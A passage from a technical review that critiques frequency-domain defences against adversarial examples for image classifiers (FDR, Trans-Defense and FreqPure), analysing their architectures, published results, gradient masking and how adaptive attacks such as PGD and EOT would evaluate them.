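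An inverse Fourier transform returns the result to the spatial domain, and three further convolutions help turn it back into a colour picture.

Huang and colleagues intend the middle step to filter out adversarial frequencies. As the formulas stand, it cannot treat one frequency differently from another, because a 1 × 1 convolution uses the same weights at every (u, v). The effect is easy to work out for a single feature map z. The real part of its transform comes from the component of z that stays the same when the map is turned by 180 degrees, and the imaginary part comes from the component that changes sign. Leaving out the constants b₁ and b₂, the inverse transform therefore gives

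z′ = ½(w₁ + w₂) · z + ½(w₁ − w₂) · z̃

where z̃ is the map turned by 180 degrees, with wrap-around at the edges. The layer blends the map with a rotated copy of itself. If w₁ and w₂ are equal, it only rescales the map. The constant b₁ adds a spike at one corner, and b₂ adds nothing to the real output. With several feature maps, the weights also mix the maps, but in the same way at every frequency.

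To weaken high frequencies more than low ones, the layer would need a separate weight for each frequency. An activation function between the two transforms would also change the calculation by making the response depend on the size of the coefficient. The formulas contain neither. The ordinary convolutions before and after this step can blur or sharpen, so the whole network may still learn to filter, but the Fourier transform would contribute little to the filtering.

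The experiments do not settle the matter, because Huang and colleagues never remove the transform while keeping the convolutions. The training objective is also unclear. When describing the classifier, they mention cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, but they name no loss for matching the rebuilt image to the clean one.

### What the FDR scores measure

Huang and colleagues tested FDR on MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. Their classifier, a small network based on the early convolutional design LeNet, had clean accuracies of 99.14%, 92.68% and 81.42% respectively. The attacks were FGSM, DeepFool, C&W, BIM and MJSMA, a version of JSMA, which alters a few influential pixels.

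They also tested a version called FDR GM, which randomly resizes the picture before reconstructing it. The table gives detection accuracy in per cent for reconstruction alone, resizing alone and both together.

| Dataset | Version | FGSM | DeepFool | C&W | BIM | MJSMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Reconstruction (FDR) | 64.63 | 92.46 | 93.58 | 45.70 | 56.43 |
| MNIST | Resizing | 38.54 | 54.85 | 68.59 | 27.48 | 37.59 |
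| MNIST | Both (FDR GM) | 67.47 | 85.43 | 88.23 | 61.08 | 63.51 |
| CIFAR-10 | Reconstruction (FDR) | 43.87 | 44.55 | 47.58 | 77.05 | 49.36 |
| CIFAR-10 | Resizing | 27.48 | 37.59 | 18.65 | 25.86 | 37.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Both (FDR GM) | 48.24 | 54.08 | 51.05 | 71.15 | 60.39 |
| SVHN | Reconstruction (FDR) | 27.52 | 15.70 | 18.80 | 33.30 | 19.53 |
| SVHN | Resizing | 48.74 | 58.65 | 46.47 | 58.52 | 56.57 |
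| SVHN | Both (FDR GM) | 75.18 | 81.55 | 77.52 | 82.42 | 74.06 |

FDR GM beat the three detectors it was compared with under most attacks, but its absolute scores were modest. On CIFAR-10 it missed about half of the C&W images. On SVHN, the frequency step (reconstruction) evidently needed the spatial step (resizing) to work. Reconstruction alone did worse than resizing alone under every attack, and adding resizing to it raised detection by 48 to 66 percentage points.

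The resizing rows for MNIST and CIFAR-10 both contain the values 27.48 and 37.59 side by side, but under different attacks, so one row may contain a copying error. The MJSMA score for FDR GM on CIFAR-10 also differs between the main comparison (60.39%) and the ablation (61.39%).

More seriously, Huang and colleagues do not report the false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean pictures that FDR flags. They write only that normal pictures are often immune to the frequency operation. The false-alarm rate matters because a detector could catch every adversarial image simply by flagging every picture. If ten of 1,000 incoming pictures were adversarial and the detector caught half of them, a false-alarm rate of 10% would give the operator five correct warnings and 99 false ones.

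The scores are unlikely to come from a mixture of clean and attacked images, because a detector that flagged no images would score 50% on an even mixture, far above FDR's 15.70% under DeepFool on SVHN.

If the scores cover only successful adversarial images, they are an upper limit on the share of images whose correct label the reconstruction restored. Restoring the correct label always changes the label and so triggers detection, but replacing one wrong label with another also triggers it. Under that assumption, FDR GM restored the correct label for at most 51.05% of the C&W images on CIFAR-10.

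Some of the attacks were also much more visible than the published quality figures suggest. FGSM and BIM used budgets from 0.1 to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A budget of 0.1 allows changes of about 25 of the 255 brightness steps, three times the common budget of 8/255. Huang and colleagues measure visibility by the peak signal-to-noise ratio,

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(P² / MSE)

where P is the largest possible pixel value and MSE is the mean squared change. A higher value means a fainter perturbation. If every pixel changes by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, then P = 1, MSE = 0.01 and the PSNR is 20 dB. The published value for FGSM at 0.1 on CIFAR-10 is 68.31 dB. Setting P to 255 while leaving the pixels on the smaller scale gives 68.13 dB, and the same mistake would explain the values at 0.2 and 0.3. The published figures thus appear to be about 48 dB too high.

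Large perturbations may make the test easier for a detector, since a strong pattern can be easier to recognise than a faint one. BIM also seems to have run below full strength. At a budget of 0.1 on CIFAR-10, it succeeded on 89.59% of images, while one-step FGSM succeeded on 95.59%. An iterative attack should do at least as well as a one-step attack with the same goal.

The reported success rates are for the classifier alone, and Huang and colleagues describe no attack on the detector. An attacker who knew about FDR would need a picture x′ for which the classifier gives the same wrong label t before and after reconstruction. Writing f for the classifier and g for the reconstruction, the attacker could search within the budget for a picture that minimises

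L(f(x′), t) + L(f(g(x′)), t)

This is harder than fooling the classifier once and may need a larger perturbation. But the Fourier transform and the convolutions have usable gradients, so an attacker can attempt it directly with PGD. Huang and colleagues acknowledge the problem for other detectors, writing that an attacker who understands a detection principle will adjust the attack to evade it.

An attacker who doesn't know about a detector may still evade it by making the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. Athalye and colleagues found that a detector based on distances between neighbouring images missed high-confidence adversarial images computed without knowledge of it. Huang and colleagues explain the C&W parameter κ, which controls this confidence, but report results only for different numbers of iterations.

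### Gradient masking as a design feature

Huang and colleagues call the random resizing step "gradient masking" and present it as an improvement. The step randomly picks a width and height close to the original ones, passes the resized image to the reconstruction network and restores the original size at the end. They reason that resizing may destroy the delicate structure of perturbations, and that an attacker cannot prepare for a size the system has not chosen yet.

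In most of the literature, gradient masking is a flaw in which a defence lacks gradients useful to an attacker, even though harmful perturbations still exist within the budget. Athalye and colleagues distinguish defences that learn during training to mislead gradient methods from those designed to obstruct them. They use the term "obfuscated gradients" for the second kind, which includes random resizing.

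Masking can inflate a robustness score because robust accuracy depends on the search as well as on the classifier. If PGD finds no successful perturbation, the tester counts the picture as correctly classified. The result is the same whether no such perturbation exists or the gradient led the search in the wrong direction. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, define a quantity for this gap:

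obscurity = true adversarial risk − measured adversarial risk

The true risk is the average loss under the worst permitted perturbation, and the measured risk is the average loss under the perturbations that a particular attack finds. Obscurity is the part of the measured accuracy that a better attack would remove. Uesato and colleagues suggest asking whether any given evaluation would have detected adversarial images if they existed.

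Random resizing makes a single gradient a poor guide for an attack. Suppose the gradient at each random size is the sum of a shared part of length 1, which helps at every size, and an independent part of length 3, which helps only at that size. The cosine between a single gradient and the shared direction is then 1/√(1 + 9), or about 0.32, where 1 is perfect alignment. A one-step attack therefore moves mostly in a direction that will not help at the next size. Averaging the gradients from 20 random sizes, as in EOT, reduces the independent part to 3/√20, or about 0.67, and raises the cosine to 0.83.

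Uesato and colleagues also use SPSA, an attack that needs no gradient from the model. It draws a random list v of +1s and −1s, measures the loss at x + cv and x − cv for a small c, and multiplies v by the difference divided by 2c. The average over many draws estimates the direction in which the loss rises. Because SPSA compares the loss at two separate points, it can still work when the gradient at x is zero or undefined.

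In their tests on ImageNet, accuracy with random resizing and padding fell from 36% to below 1% at a perturbation budget of 2/255. Athalye and colleagues also broke this defence. Of the defences that have been tested, it is the most similar to the masking layer in FDR GM, although it is used without a reconstruction network.

Gradient masking probably did not produce the FDR GM scores directly, because the attacks appear to have ignored the detector and so never used a gradient through the resizing layer. In that test, the layer only disrupted perturbations made for another system. The layer would distort the score in an adaptive test that took one gradient per step and counted the resulting failed attacks as robustness.

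*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) examines Sabre, a defence that filters the frequency spectrum and reconstructs the input. A leading security conference had accepted the Sabre paper that year. Its published evaluation showed clear signs of gradient masking, which a bug in the test code had caused. Correcting one line reduced the robust accuracy to 0%. Sabre's designers responded by adding a component that their paper had not described, but the revised version contained a second bug.

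### Trans-Defense: three scales and cross-attention

In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a system that denoises the input, as the earlier filters do, and then retrains the classifier on denoised images. They observed that perturbations affect the three wavelet detail sub-bands more than the coarse one. The classifier relies on this detail, and deleting it would lower accuracy on clean images, so they train a network to repair it.

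The denoiser works at three scales. At the first, a transformer block extracts features from the whole picture, and a wavelet transform splits the picture into four sub-bands, LL, LH, HL and HH. The network adds the three detail sub-bands (LH, HL and HH) together, doubles the width and height of the result, and passes it to another transformer block. It then repeats these steps with LL as the input picture, and again with the LL sub-band of that picture. For a 32 × 32 input, the three pictures are 32, 16 and 8 pixels wide.

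Adding the detail sub-bands discards information. Pramanick and colleagues do not name the wavelet they use, but the Haar transform shows the effect. For a block with a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, the three details add up to

(3a − b − c − d)/2 = 2(a − m)

where m is the mean of the block. The sum records only how far the top-left pixel differs from the mean. If an attacker raises b by 4 and lowers c by 4, the left–right detail changes by −4, the top–bottom detail by +4 and the diagonal detail not at all, so the sum stays the same. The network can still detect this change in the picture itself, but the frequency branch at that scale receives no trace of it.

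Cross-attention merges the two sets of features. In attention, a network compares queries with keys and returns a mixture of values, giving more weight to values whose keys match the query. Trans-Defense computes the queries Q from the picture's features, and the keys K and values V from the detail features:

merged features = softmax(Q · K) · V

Softmax turns the matching scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The design follows Restormer, an image restoration network, in comparing feature channels rather than pixel positions. With 48 channels, this takes at most 48 × 48 comparisons, while comparing all positions in a 32 × 32 image would take more than a million.

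In this formula, the merged features are weighted mixtures of detail features, and the picture's own features only set the weights. The coarse content can therefore affect the output only through those weights, unless the network also has a direct connection that the formula omits. Further attention layers combine the three scales, and a final layer produces the denoised picture.

Pramanick and colleagues train the denoiser with the Charbonnier loss, which averages

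√((x̂ − x)² + η²)

over the pixel values, where x̂ is the denoised value, x is the clean one and η is a small constant. For differences much larger than η, the loss behaves like the absolute difference, so a few large errors do not dominate training as they would with squared error. Close to zero it is smooth, unlike the absolute difference.

Reducing a loss that compares pixels may not improve classification accuracy, which is a known weakness in this setting. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, trained two networks on ImageNet to match clean pixels. One was a U-Net, which carries fine detail directly from its early layers to its late ones. The other was an autoencoder, which squeezes the picture through a narrow middle layer. Under oblivious attacks at 16/255, the U-Net reduced the average pixel error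 from 0.0437 to 0.0164, but accuracy was 13.8%, slightly below the 14.4% without any defence. The autoencoder left a larger pixel error of 0.0360 but reached 36.7% accuracy.

Liao and colleagues attribute this to error amplification, in which the small perturbation left after denoising grows from layer to layer until it changes the label. They therefore trained the denoiser by comparing the classifier's responses to the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x, instead of comparing their pixels. The guided denoiser minimises ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖, where fₗ is the response of layer l, and l is either the last convolutional layer or the output scores. It thus learns to remove the changes that matter to that classifier.

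Trans-Defense keeps the pixel loss and retrains the classifier so that it can adjust to the errors the denoiser tends to leave. After training the denoiser, Pramanick and colleagues freeze its weights and train the classifier on the denoised versions of attacked images.

They call this step adversarial retraining, but it may be weaker than the usual adversarial training. For a system with denoiser D and classifier weights θ, the full version would solve

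minimise over θ the average of max over δ of L(f_θ(D(x + δ)), y)

This requires computing new perturbations against the current classifier, through the denoiser, throughout training. Pramanick and colleagues describe their step as training with augmented data but do not specify how they computed the perturbations.

### Reading the Trans-Defense results

Pramanick and colleagues tested ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. For CIFAR-10 they used a perturbation size of 0.15 in training and 0.05 in testing. The test perturbation is about 13 brightness steps, larger than the usual eight.

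On CIFAR-10, an undefended ResNet-34 correctly classified 92.11% of clean images, but only 1.31% of images attacked with MI-FGSM. The table gives percentage accuracies under attack for the full system, partial versions of it, and two of the other defences tested, all with ResNet-34. GCTHFA-GAN is an earlier purifier co-written by a Trans-Defense researcher.

| Defence | FGSM | PGD | MI-FGSM | BIM |
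|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 61.71 | 64.81 | 58.75 | 63.25 |
| GCTHFA-GAN | 81.30 | 80.96 | 84.25 | 81.15 |
| Trans-Defense, one attention head | 65.71 | 62.61 | 59.95 | 63.58 |
| Trans-Defense, no retraining | 71.71 | 74.81 | 68.75 | 73.25 |
| Trans-Defense, full system | 84.06 | 83.29 | 83.95 | 83.91 |

The full system scored highest under three of the four attacks. On the other two datasets, it scored highest under all four, with at least 98.37% on MNIST and at least 88.54% on Fashion-MNIST.

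These figures cannot show how robust the system is, because Pramanick and colleagues do not say whether the attack gradients passed through the denoiser. They also report no results for AutoAttack or a transfer attack, either of which would have given a second measurement under known conditions.

The attacks appear to have been weak, because accuracy under all four lies within 0.77 points even though FGSM takes one step and the others take many. Iterative attacks optimised against the whole system should have done clearly more damage than FGSM. Nearly equal results are more likely when the attacks target something other than the whole system, or when the gradients are of little use.

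The attack that Pramanick and colleagues ran on their adversarial training baseline was also probably weaker than a full white-box attack. They report 64.81% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.05. In the comparison by Athalye and colleagues, a CIFAR-10 network trained with the same method kept 47% accuracy under white-box attack at the smaller budget of 0.031. Different networks and training runs could explain part of the gap, but accuracy should fall as the budget grows.

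The results also don't show how the defence affects accuracy on clean pictures. They give one clean accuracy per dataset for all the defences compared, and the 92.11% for CIFAR-10 matches the figure Pramanick and colleagues give for the undefended ResNet-34. The defended system may do worse, since every clean picture passes through the denoiser to a retrained classifier. Without the defended system's clean accuracy, one can't tell how much of the roughly 16% error rate under attack would have occurred anyway.

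In the ablation on CIFAR-10, Trans-Defense without retraining is exactly 10.00 points more accurate under each of the four attacks than adversarial training is in the main comparison. On the other two datasets, six of the eight corresponding differences are also whole numbers, between 2.00 and 7.00 points. The paper does not explain this unusual pattern.

The benefit credited to retraining is measured against the CIFAR-10 row. Subtracting that row from the full system's scores gives gains of 12.35 points under FGSM, 8.48 under PGD, 15.20 under MI-FGSM and 10.66 under BIM. Pramanick and colleagues summarise the improvement as 10–12%, but across all three datasets it ranges from 6.53 to 15.20 points.

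The number of attention heads made a larger difference. Each head matches queries and keys separately, and using four heads instead of one raised CIFAR-10 accuracy by 18 to 24 points. With one head, the system was about as accurate as adversarial training, and slightly less accurate under PGD. On MNIST, the extra heads raised accuracy by at most 1.27 points.

No experiment removes the wavelet branch, so the published results don't show how much of the benefit comes from the wavelets and how much from training a large denoiser on attacked pictures. Replacing the summed sub-bands with a second copy of the picture and retraining the network at the same size would test whether frequency information helps.

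### The guided denoiser under white-box attack

The closest earlier defence that has been thoroughly attacked is the guided denoiser of 2017. Like Trans-Defense, it is a neural network trained on adversarial images to clean every input, but it works only on pixels and leaves the classifier unchanged. Liao and colleagues produced 210,000 training images from 30,000 ImageNet photographs, using one-step and iterative attacks with perturbation limits from 1/255 to 16/255. Their entry won the defence competition at the NIPS machine learning conference by a large margin.

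Competition attackers had no access to the defences, and denoising does help in that setting. Even the U-Net trained on pixels raised accuracy from 41.0% to 55.7% against perturbations of 16/255 computed on a different network. Uesato and colleagues consider the guided denoiser real progress against such attackers. Liao and colleagues also reported results for what they called white-box attacks, but according to a footnote, these are oblivious attacks under the usual definition.

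In 2018, Athalye and Carlini used the published code to run unmodified PGD through the denoiser and the classifier together, in the same note in which they broke pixel deflection. At a budget of 4/255, accuracy fell to 0%, and targeted attacks succeeded on every image. Uesato and colleagues separately found that accuracy fell from 75% to 0% at only 2/255.

Ordinary PGD was enough because the guided denoiser is deterministic and differentiable. It estimates the perturbation n(x) and subtracts it, so the classifier receives x − n(x). By the chain rule, the gradient for the attacker is

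(I − J)ᵀ g

where g is the classifier's gradient at the denoised picture, I is the identity matrix and J is the matrix of derivatives of n. If the denoiser would recognise and cancel a change, the factor I − J makes that change unattractive to the attacker. The gradient favours changes that the denoiser misses or turns into harmful ones. The denoiser had learned from perturbations computed without this information, so its training gave it little reason to resist them.

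The same calculation applies to Trans-Defense. The wavelet transform is linear, and the convolutions, attention layers and activation functions that Pramanick and colleagues describe all have usable gradients, so an attacker would not need BPDA. The attacker would not need EOT either, because the denoiser is not random.

The 0% does not necessarily apply to Trans-Defense, which retrains its classifier and may make it more robust. However, two cases examined by Athalye and colleagues suggest caution about expecting this gain. Adding the PixelDefend purifier to an adversarially trained classifier made it no more robust. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on–off values, did worse than adversarial training alone. When adversarially trained against its designers' own attack, it kept 80% accuracy under that attack but only 30% under BPDA at 0.031, compared with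 47% for plain adversarial training. Athalye and colleagues attribute this to the weak attack used in training, which left the network vulnerable to a stronger one.

A useful test of Trans-Defense would run PGD and AutoAttack through the denoiser and the retrained classifier at a perturbation size of 0.05, then run the same attacks on an adversarially trained ResNet-34 without a denoiser. The denoiser would be worth including only if the combined system were more accurate under these attacks. Pramanick and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers can run this comparison.

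## Diffusion purification that keeps low-frequency amplitude and phase (FreqPure, 2025)

Unlike the Trans-Defense denoiser, which was trained on attacked images, a diffusion purifier is trained only on clean ones. It adds enough random noise to the input to swamp a small perturbation, then uses a generative model to turn the noisy image back into a realistic one. The classifier needs no retraining, and the operator can use a pretrained generative model.

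The noise also covers genuine image content, which the model may reconstruct wrongly. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* describes FreqPure, a purifier that Gaozheng Pei and colleagues designed to limit this damage. At every step of the reconstruction, FreqPure uses the input's lowest-frequency components to correct the model's image. Pei and colleagues presented the paper in July 2025 as a spotlight poster at ICML, a leading machine learning conference.

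### Adding noise and removing it

A diffusion model begins with a fixed rule for adding noise. At time t, the noisy version of a picture x₀ is

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε

where ε is a list of independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor ᾱₜ falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as t rises, so the picture gradually fades into noise. Developers train a neural network to predict ε from xₜ and t. To generate a new picture, they start from pure noise and run the process backwards, removing a little of the predicted noise at a time. To purify a picture, the defender adds noise only up to an intermediate time t* and runs the process backwards from there.

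Diffusion models usually work with pixel values from −1 to 1, so a perturbation budget of 8/255 becomes about 0.063. At ᾱ = 0.9, the perturbation shrinks to about 0.06 per value, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.316, which makes it roughly five times as strong as the perturbation in any single pixel.

However, a perturbation of 0.06 in every value of a CIFAR-10 picture has a total length of about 3.3, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.316 along that or any other fixed direction. A program given the pattern to look for would find it easily, so the noise doesn't erase the perturbation. Purification works only if the generative model treats the pattern as noise, and an attacker who optimises through the model can look for patterns that it treats as content.

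More noise hides the perturbation better but destroys more of the image. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) is the standard purifier of this kind. In the ImageNet comparison by Pei and colleagues, raising its t*, which sets how much noise is added, from 0.2 to 0.3 increased robust accuracy from 40.63% to 48.24% and lowered clean accuracy from 73.96% to 72.85%. At 0.4, robust accuracy fell to 41.67% and clean accuracy to 61.71%.

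One earlier remedy guided the reconstruction with the attacked input to keep it close to the original scene. In their conference slides, Pei and colleagues argue that this brings the perturbation back. They therefore looked for a part of the input that the attacker has hardly altered and used only that as the guide.

### Looking for a clean part of the input

Pei and colleagues attacked 512 ImageNet pictures with PGD and AutoAttack at several perturbation budgets. They used five networks, including a vision transformer and the convolutional networks ResNet50 and DenseNet121. The average percentage change in amplitude and the average absolute change in phase both rose with frequency.

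Like other relative measures, the amplitude curve would rise even if the perturbation were equally strong at every frequency. The phase curve would rise too, although it involves no division. A change of size 1 at right angles to a component turns its phase by 0.01 radians if the component's amplitude is 100, but by about 0.2 radians if the amplitude is 5.

A relative measure is still suitable because it shows which components of an attacked image stay close to their clean values, and in these measurements the low-frequency components did. However, these attacks targeted classifiers without a purifier, and an adaptive attack might alter the low-frequency components more.

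### How noise damages amplitude and phase

Pei and colleagues also prove two approximate results about the noise that a purifier adds. The noise adds a random complex number to each Fourier coefficient. With an orthonormal transform, this number has the same average energy, 1 − ᾱₜ, at every frequency. If the clean coefficient has amplitude A and is much stronger than the noise, the variance of the noisy amplitude is

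Var(amplitude) ≈ (1 − ᾱₜ)/2 − (1 − ᾱₜ)² / (16 · A² · ᾱₜ)

For the phase, they treat the noise as an arrow of known length added in a random direction to the arrow that represents the picture's coefficient. K is the length of the noise arrow divided by that of the faded picture coefficient, √ᾱₜ · A. Averaging over all directions gives

Var(phase change) ≈ 1/√(1 − K²) − 1

for K below 1. As t rises, the noise grows and the picture fades, so both variances increase. From this, Pei and colleagues conclude that existing diffusion purifiers damage all frequencies and harm the picture excessively.

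The table applies the formulas to a coarse component with amplitude 10 and a fine component with amplitude 1, using ᾱ = 0.9 and noise of typical strength.

| Component | Amplitude after fading | Standard deviation of amplitude | As a share of faded amplitude | Standard deviation of phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse, amplitude 10 | 9.49 | 0.22 | 2.4% | 0.02 radians |
| Fine, amplitude 1 | 0.95 | 0.22 | 23% | 0.25 radians |

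The noise changes both amplitudes by the same absolute amount, but the relative change is about ten times larger for the fine component. The noise therefore does the least relative damage to the coarse components, which FreqPure protects. Even at ᾱ = 0.5, the standard deviation of the coarse phase is only about 0.07 radians. By then the noise is as strong as the fine component, so the phase formula no longer applies to that component.

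The theorems also do not justify the word "excessively", because they apply to the noisy picture, whereas the classifier receives the picture after the generative model has repaired it. How much damage remains depends on the model and can only be measured by experiment.

The amplitude formula also fails for weak components under heavy noise. For A = 1 and ᾱ = 0.1 it gives a variance of about −0.06, which is impossible. The theorem in the main text has A where the corrected version in the appendix has A², and the last line of the proof has the variance decreasing with time, though it must increase for the theorem to hold. These slips don't affect the general point that more noise does more harm.

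### One step of the reconstruction

FreqPure adds noise to the attacked picture up to time t*. It then repeats the following steps until t reaches zero.

1. The network's noise prediction Z gives an estimate of the clean picture, x̂ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · Z) / √ᾱₜ.
2. A Fourier transform splits each colour channel of the estimate and of the attacked input into amplitudes and phases.
3. At frequencies less than a distance D_A from zero, the input's amplitude replaces the estimate's.
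4. At frequencies less than D_P from zero, the estimate's phase moves to the nearest value within δ of the input's phase. A phase that already lies in this range stays as it is.
5. An inverse transform turns the amplitudes and phases into a corrected estimate x̃.
6. The next picture, xₜ₋₁, is a weighted sum of x̃ and xₜ plus a little fresh noise.

The last step weights x̃ by √ᾱₜ₋₁ · βₜ/(1 − ᾱₜ) and xₜ by √αₜ · (1 − ᾱₜ₋₁)/(1 − ᾱₜ), where αₜ = ᾱₜ/ᾱₜ₋₁ and βₜ = 1 − αₜ. The printed formulas have α in several places where the rule for adding noise requires ᾱ.

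For example, suppose a coefficient has amplitude 12 and phase 0.50 in the input, but amplitude 9 and phase 0.90 in the estimate, and δ is 0.20. Step 3 changes the estimate's amplitude from 9 to 12. Step 4 allows phases from 0.30 to 0.70, so it changes the phase from 0.90 to 0.70. Together, the two steps reduce the estimate's distance from the input coefficient in the complex plane from 5.1 to 2.4.

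Pei and colleagues treat amplitude and phase differently because they think attacks barely affect low-frequency amplitudes but damage phases at every frequency. Copying the phase outright would keep part of the perturbation and could also make the model restore fine detail incorrectly. The range δ lets the model correct the phase slightly. *MANI-Pure* later reused both corrections in its own reverse process.

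### Where the paper contradicts itself

The description above follows the prose of the FreqPure paper, which differs from its formulas and pseudocode in two places.

The paper's text says that the purifier starts from a noisy version of the attacked picture, but the pseudocode starts from pure noise. If it does start from pure noise, information about the input could reach the classifier only through the coarse components that steps 3 and 4 supply. FreqPure did best on CIFAR-10 with D_A = 3, D_P = 2 and δ = 0.2. In a 32 × 32 channel, only 25 of the 1,024 coefficients lie closer than 3 to zero frequency, and only 9 lie closer than 2.

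Many of these values are also redundant, because opposite frequencies of a real-valued picture have equal amplitudes and opposite phases. Each channel therefore contributes 13 independent amplitudes and 4 independent phases, apart from the sign of its mean. The whole colour picture contributes 51 numbers out of 3,072, and 12 of them are phases that may be off by up to 0.2 radians. No classifier could reach the reported 92% clean accuracy from so little, so the prose must be right on this point. Even the CIFAR-10 network that Wang and colleagues trained on all frequencies within radius 8 reached only 71.5%.

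The second contradiction is in the phase formula. As printed, it projects the input's own low-frequency phase onto a range around itself, which changes nothing. The estimate's phase doesn't appear in that term, and δ would have no effect. Yet Pei and colleagues plot accuracy for different combinations of D_P and δ, and the abstract and prose describe projecting the estimate's phase into the input's range. Step 4 above uses the version that fits these statements.

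An implementation of that step must treat phases as angles on a circle. If the input's phase is 3.10 radians and the estimate's is −3.10, the two directions differ by only about 0.08 radians, so the estimate should stay as it is. Clipping −3.10 to the interval from 2.90 to 3.30 would instead change it to 2.90, which is farther from the input's phase than the original estimate was.

### What reaches the classifier unchanged

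In the last round ᾱₜ₋₁ is 1, so step 6 gives the corrected estimate a weight of 1 and the noisy picture a weight of 0. Diffusion models normally add no fresh noise in that round. The purified picture then has the same 25 low-frequency amplitudes per channel as the attacked input, apart from any later rounding or clipping of pixel values, so any changes an attacker makes to those amplitudes reach the classifier.

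On CIFAR-10, the retained frequencies give an attacker little to work with. If the classifier's gradient were spread evenly over all frequencies, an attacker with a small l2 budget who could change only the 17 retained numbers out of 1,024 in each channel would keep about 13% of the effect (√(17/1,024)). An attacker will therefore probably need to rely mainly on the noisy picture, by finding changes that the generative model reproduces.

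The frequency steps do little to hide the gradients from such a search. A Fourier transform is linear, and copying an amplitude has a usable derivative unless the amplitude is zero. The clipped phase follows the estimate inside the permitted range and the input outside it, so it is differentiable except at the two ends of the range. The difficulty comes from the diffusion model's many rounds and the fresh noise in each.

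### Three robust accuracies for one defence

Pei and colleagues tested FreqPure on CIFAR-10 against three attacks, which all account for the purifier to some degree and use an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

The first attack combines BPDA with EOT, taking 100 steps and averaging 20 random draws at each. The second is the version of AutoAttack for randomised defences, also with 100 steps. The third is PGD with EOT, with 200 steps of size 0.007 (about 1.8/255) and 20 draws per step.

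For white-box attacks, Pei and colleagues compute the gradient with a surrogate process that removes the same total amount of noise as the purifier in fewer, larger steps. The surrogate is short enough for ordinary backpropagation, but the gradient is that of a slightly different purifier. The older adjoint method gives the exact gradient in theory, but it depends on a numerical solver and tends to make defences look more robust than they are.

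The table gives percentage accuracies with WideResNet-28-10 as the classifier. Lee and Kim published their purifier in 2023, and Bai and colleagues published theirs in 2024. The last row shows the one of three adversarially trained networks whose lowest score was highest. These networks aren't random, so attacking them with PGD doesn't require EOT.

| Defence | Clean | BPDA+EOT | AutoAttack | PGD |
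|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqPure | 92.19 | 89.07 | 77.35 | 59.39 |
| DiffPure | 90.07 | 81.45 | 63.60 | 56.84 |
| Lee and Kim | 90.16 | 88.40 | 70.47 | 55.82 |
| Bai and colleagues | 91.41 | 85.51 | 77.08 | 49.22 |
| Adversarial training | 88.54 | – | 63.38 | 65.93 |

PGD ran for only half as many steps against the purifier of Bai and colleagues because of the computation required, so the purifier's score of 49.22% may still be too high.

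FreqPure's three robust accuracies differ by almost 30 points, although the defence and the budget are the same. An attacker can choose the most effective method, so the defence should be judged by the lowest figure, 59.39% under PGD. The other two are higher mainly because BPDA and AutoAttack missed many perturbations that PGD found.

Even 59.39% may be too high. If a picture counted as correct only when it was classified correctly under all three attacks, FreqPure's accuracy would be between about 41% and 59%. The lower figure applies if the attacks cause errors on different pictures, and the higher if PGD causes errors on every picture that the other two do. Pictures misclassified without any attack count as failures throughout. The published totals don't show where in this range the accuracy falls.

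BPDA probably did badly because the identity function, its usual stand-in for a purifier, is a poor approximation of this one. The identity function approximates pixel deflection almost exactly, but a diffusion purifier regenerates most of the fine detail in a picture. An attacker who assumes that every change reaches the classifier intact may therefore use most of the perturbation budget on changes that the purifier removes.

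AutoAttack includes an improved version of PGD, yet it is surprisingly weaker than PGD against all four purifiers in the table, by 7 to 28 points. Against the adversarially trained network it is stronger, lowering accuracy to 63.38% compared with 65.93% for PGD. AutoAttack had half as many steps as PGD in most cases, which may explain part of the gap. The purifiers' random noise may also interfere with its rule for reducing the step size, which depends on whether the loss is still rising, because the noise can make the loss rise or fall by chance.

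Whether FreqPure outperforms adversarial training also depends on the attack. FreqPure is 14 points more accurate than the adversarially trained network under AutoAttack, but 6.5 points less accurate under PGD. If each defence is judged by its lowest accuracy, adversarial training leads by 63.38% to 59.39%. The other two adversarially trained networks also beat FreqPure on this measure, at 62.76% and 61.04%. FreqPure's advantage is its accuracy on clean images, which is 3.65 points higher than that of the network in the table.

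Pei and colleagues acknowledge that purifiers like theirs are difficult to evaluate because accurate gradients remain hard to compute quickly. They announce a test of how the number of surrogate steps affects the attack but report no result. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) attribute much of the apparent robustness of diffusion purifiers to inaccurate gradients and improper test protocols.

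### Sampling error

Testing a diffusion purifier takes so much computation that Pei and colleagues used a fixed random sample of 512 test images. Even on this sample, a single PGD run with 200 steps and 20 draws per step requires about two million passes through the purifier.

An accuracy of 59.39% on 512 pictures has a standard error of √(0.594 × 0.406/512), or about 2.2 percentage points. Another sample of pictures could easily have given 57% or 62%. The ±0.79 that Pei and colleagues report reflects variation across three runs on the same pictures, so it doesn't include this sampling error.

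FreqPure trails adversarial training by four points, which is just under two standard errors, and leads DiffPure under PGD by 2.55 points, which is little more than one standard error. If every defence was tested on the same pictures, the differences between them are more reliable than these errors suggest, because an unusually hard sample would lower all the scores together. But FreqPure's lead over Bai and colleagues under AutoAttack is 0.27 points, or one or two pictures.

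### A larger classifier, l2 attacks and ImageNet

The next table gives FreqPure's results in the other settings. The last column contains the lowest reported accuracy of the best adversarially trained network in each comparison. All values are percentages.

| Setting | Clean | AutoAttack | PGD | Adversarial training, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255, WideResNet-70-16 | 92.52 | 78.13 | 62.50 | 66.56 |
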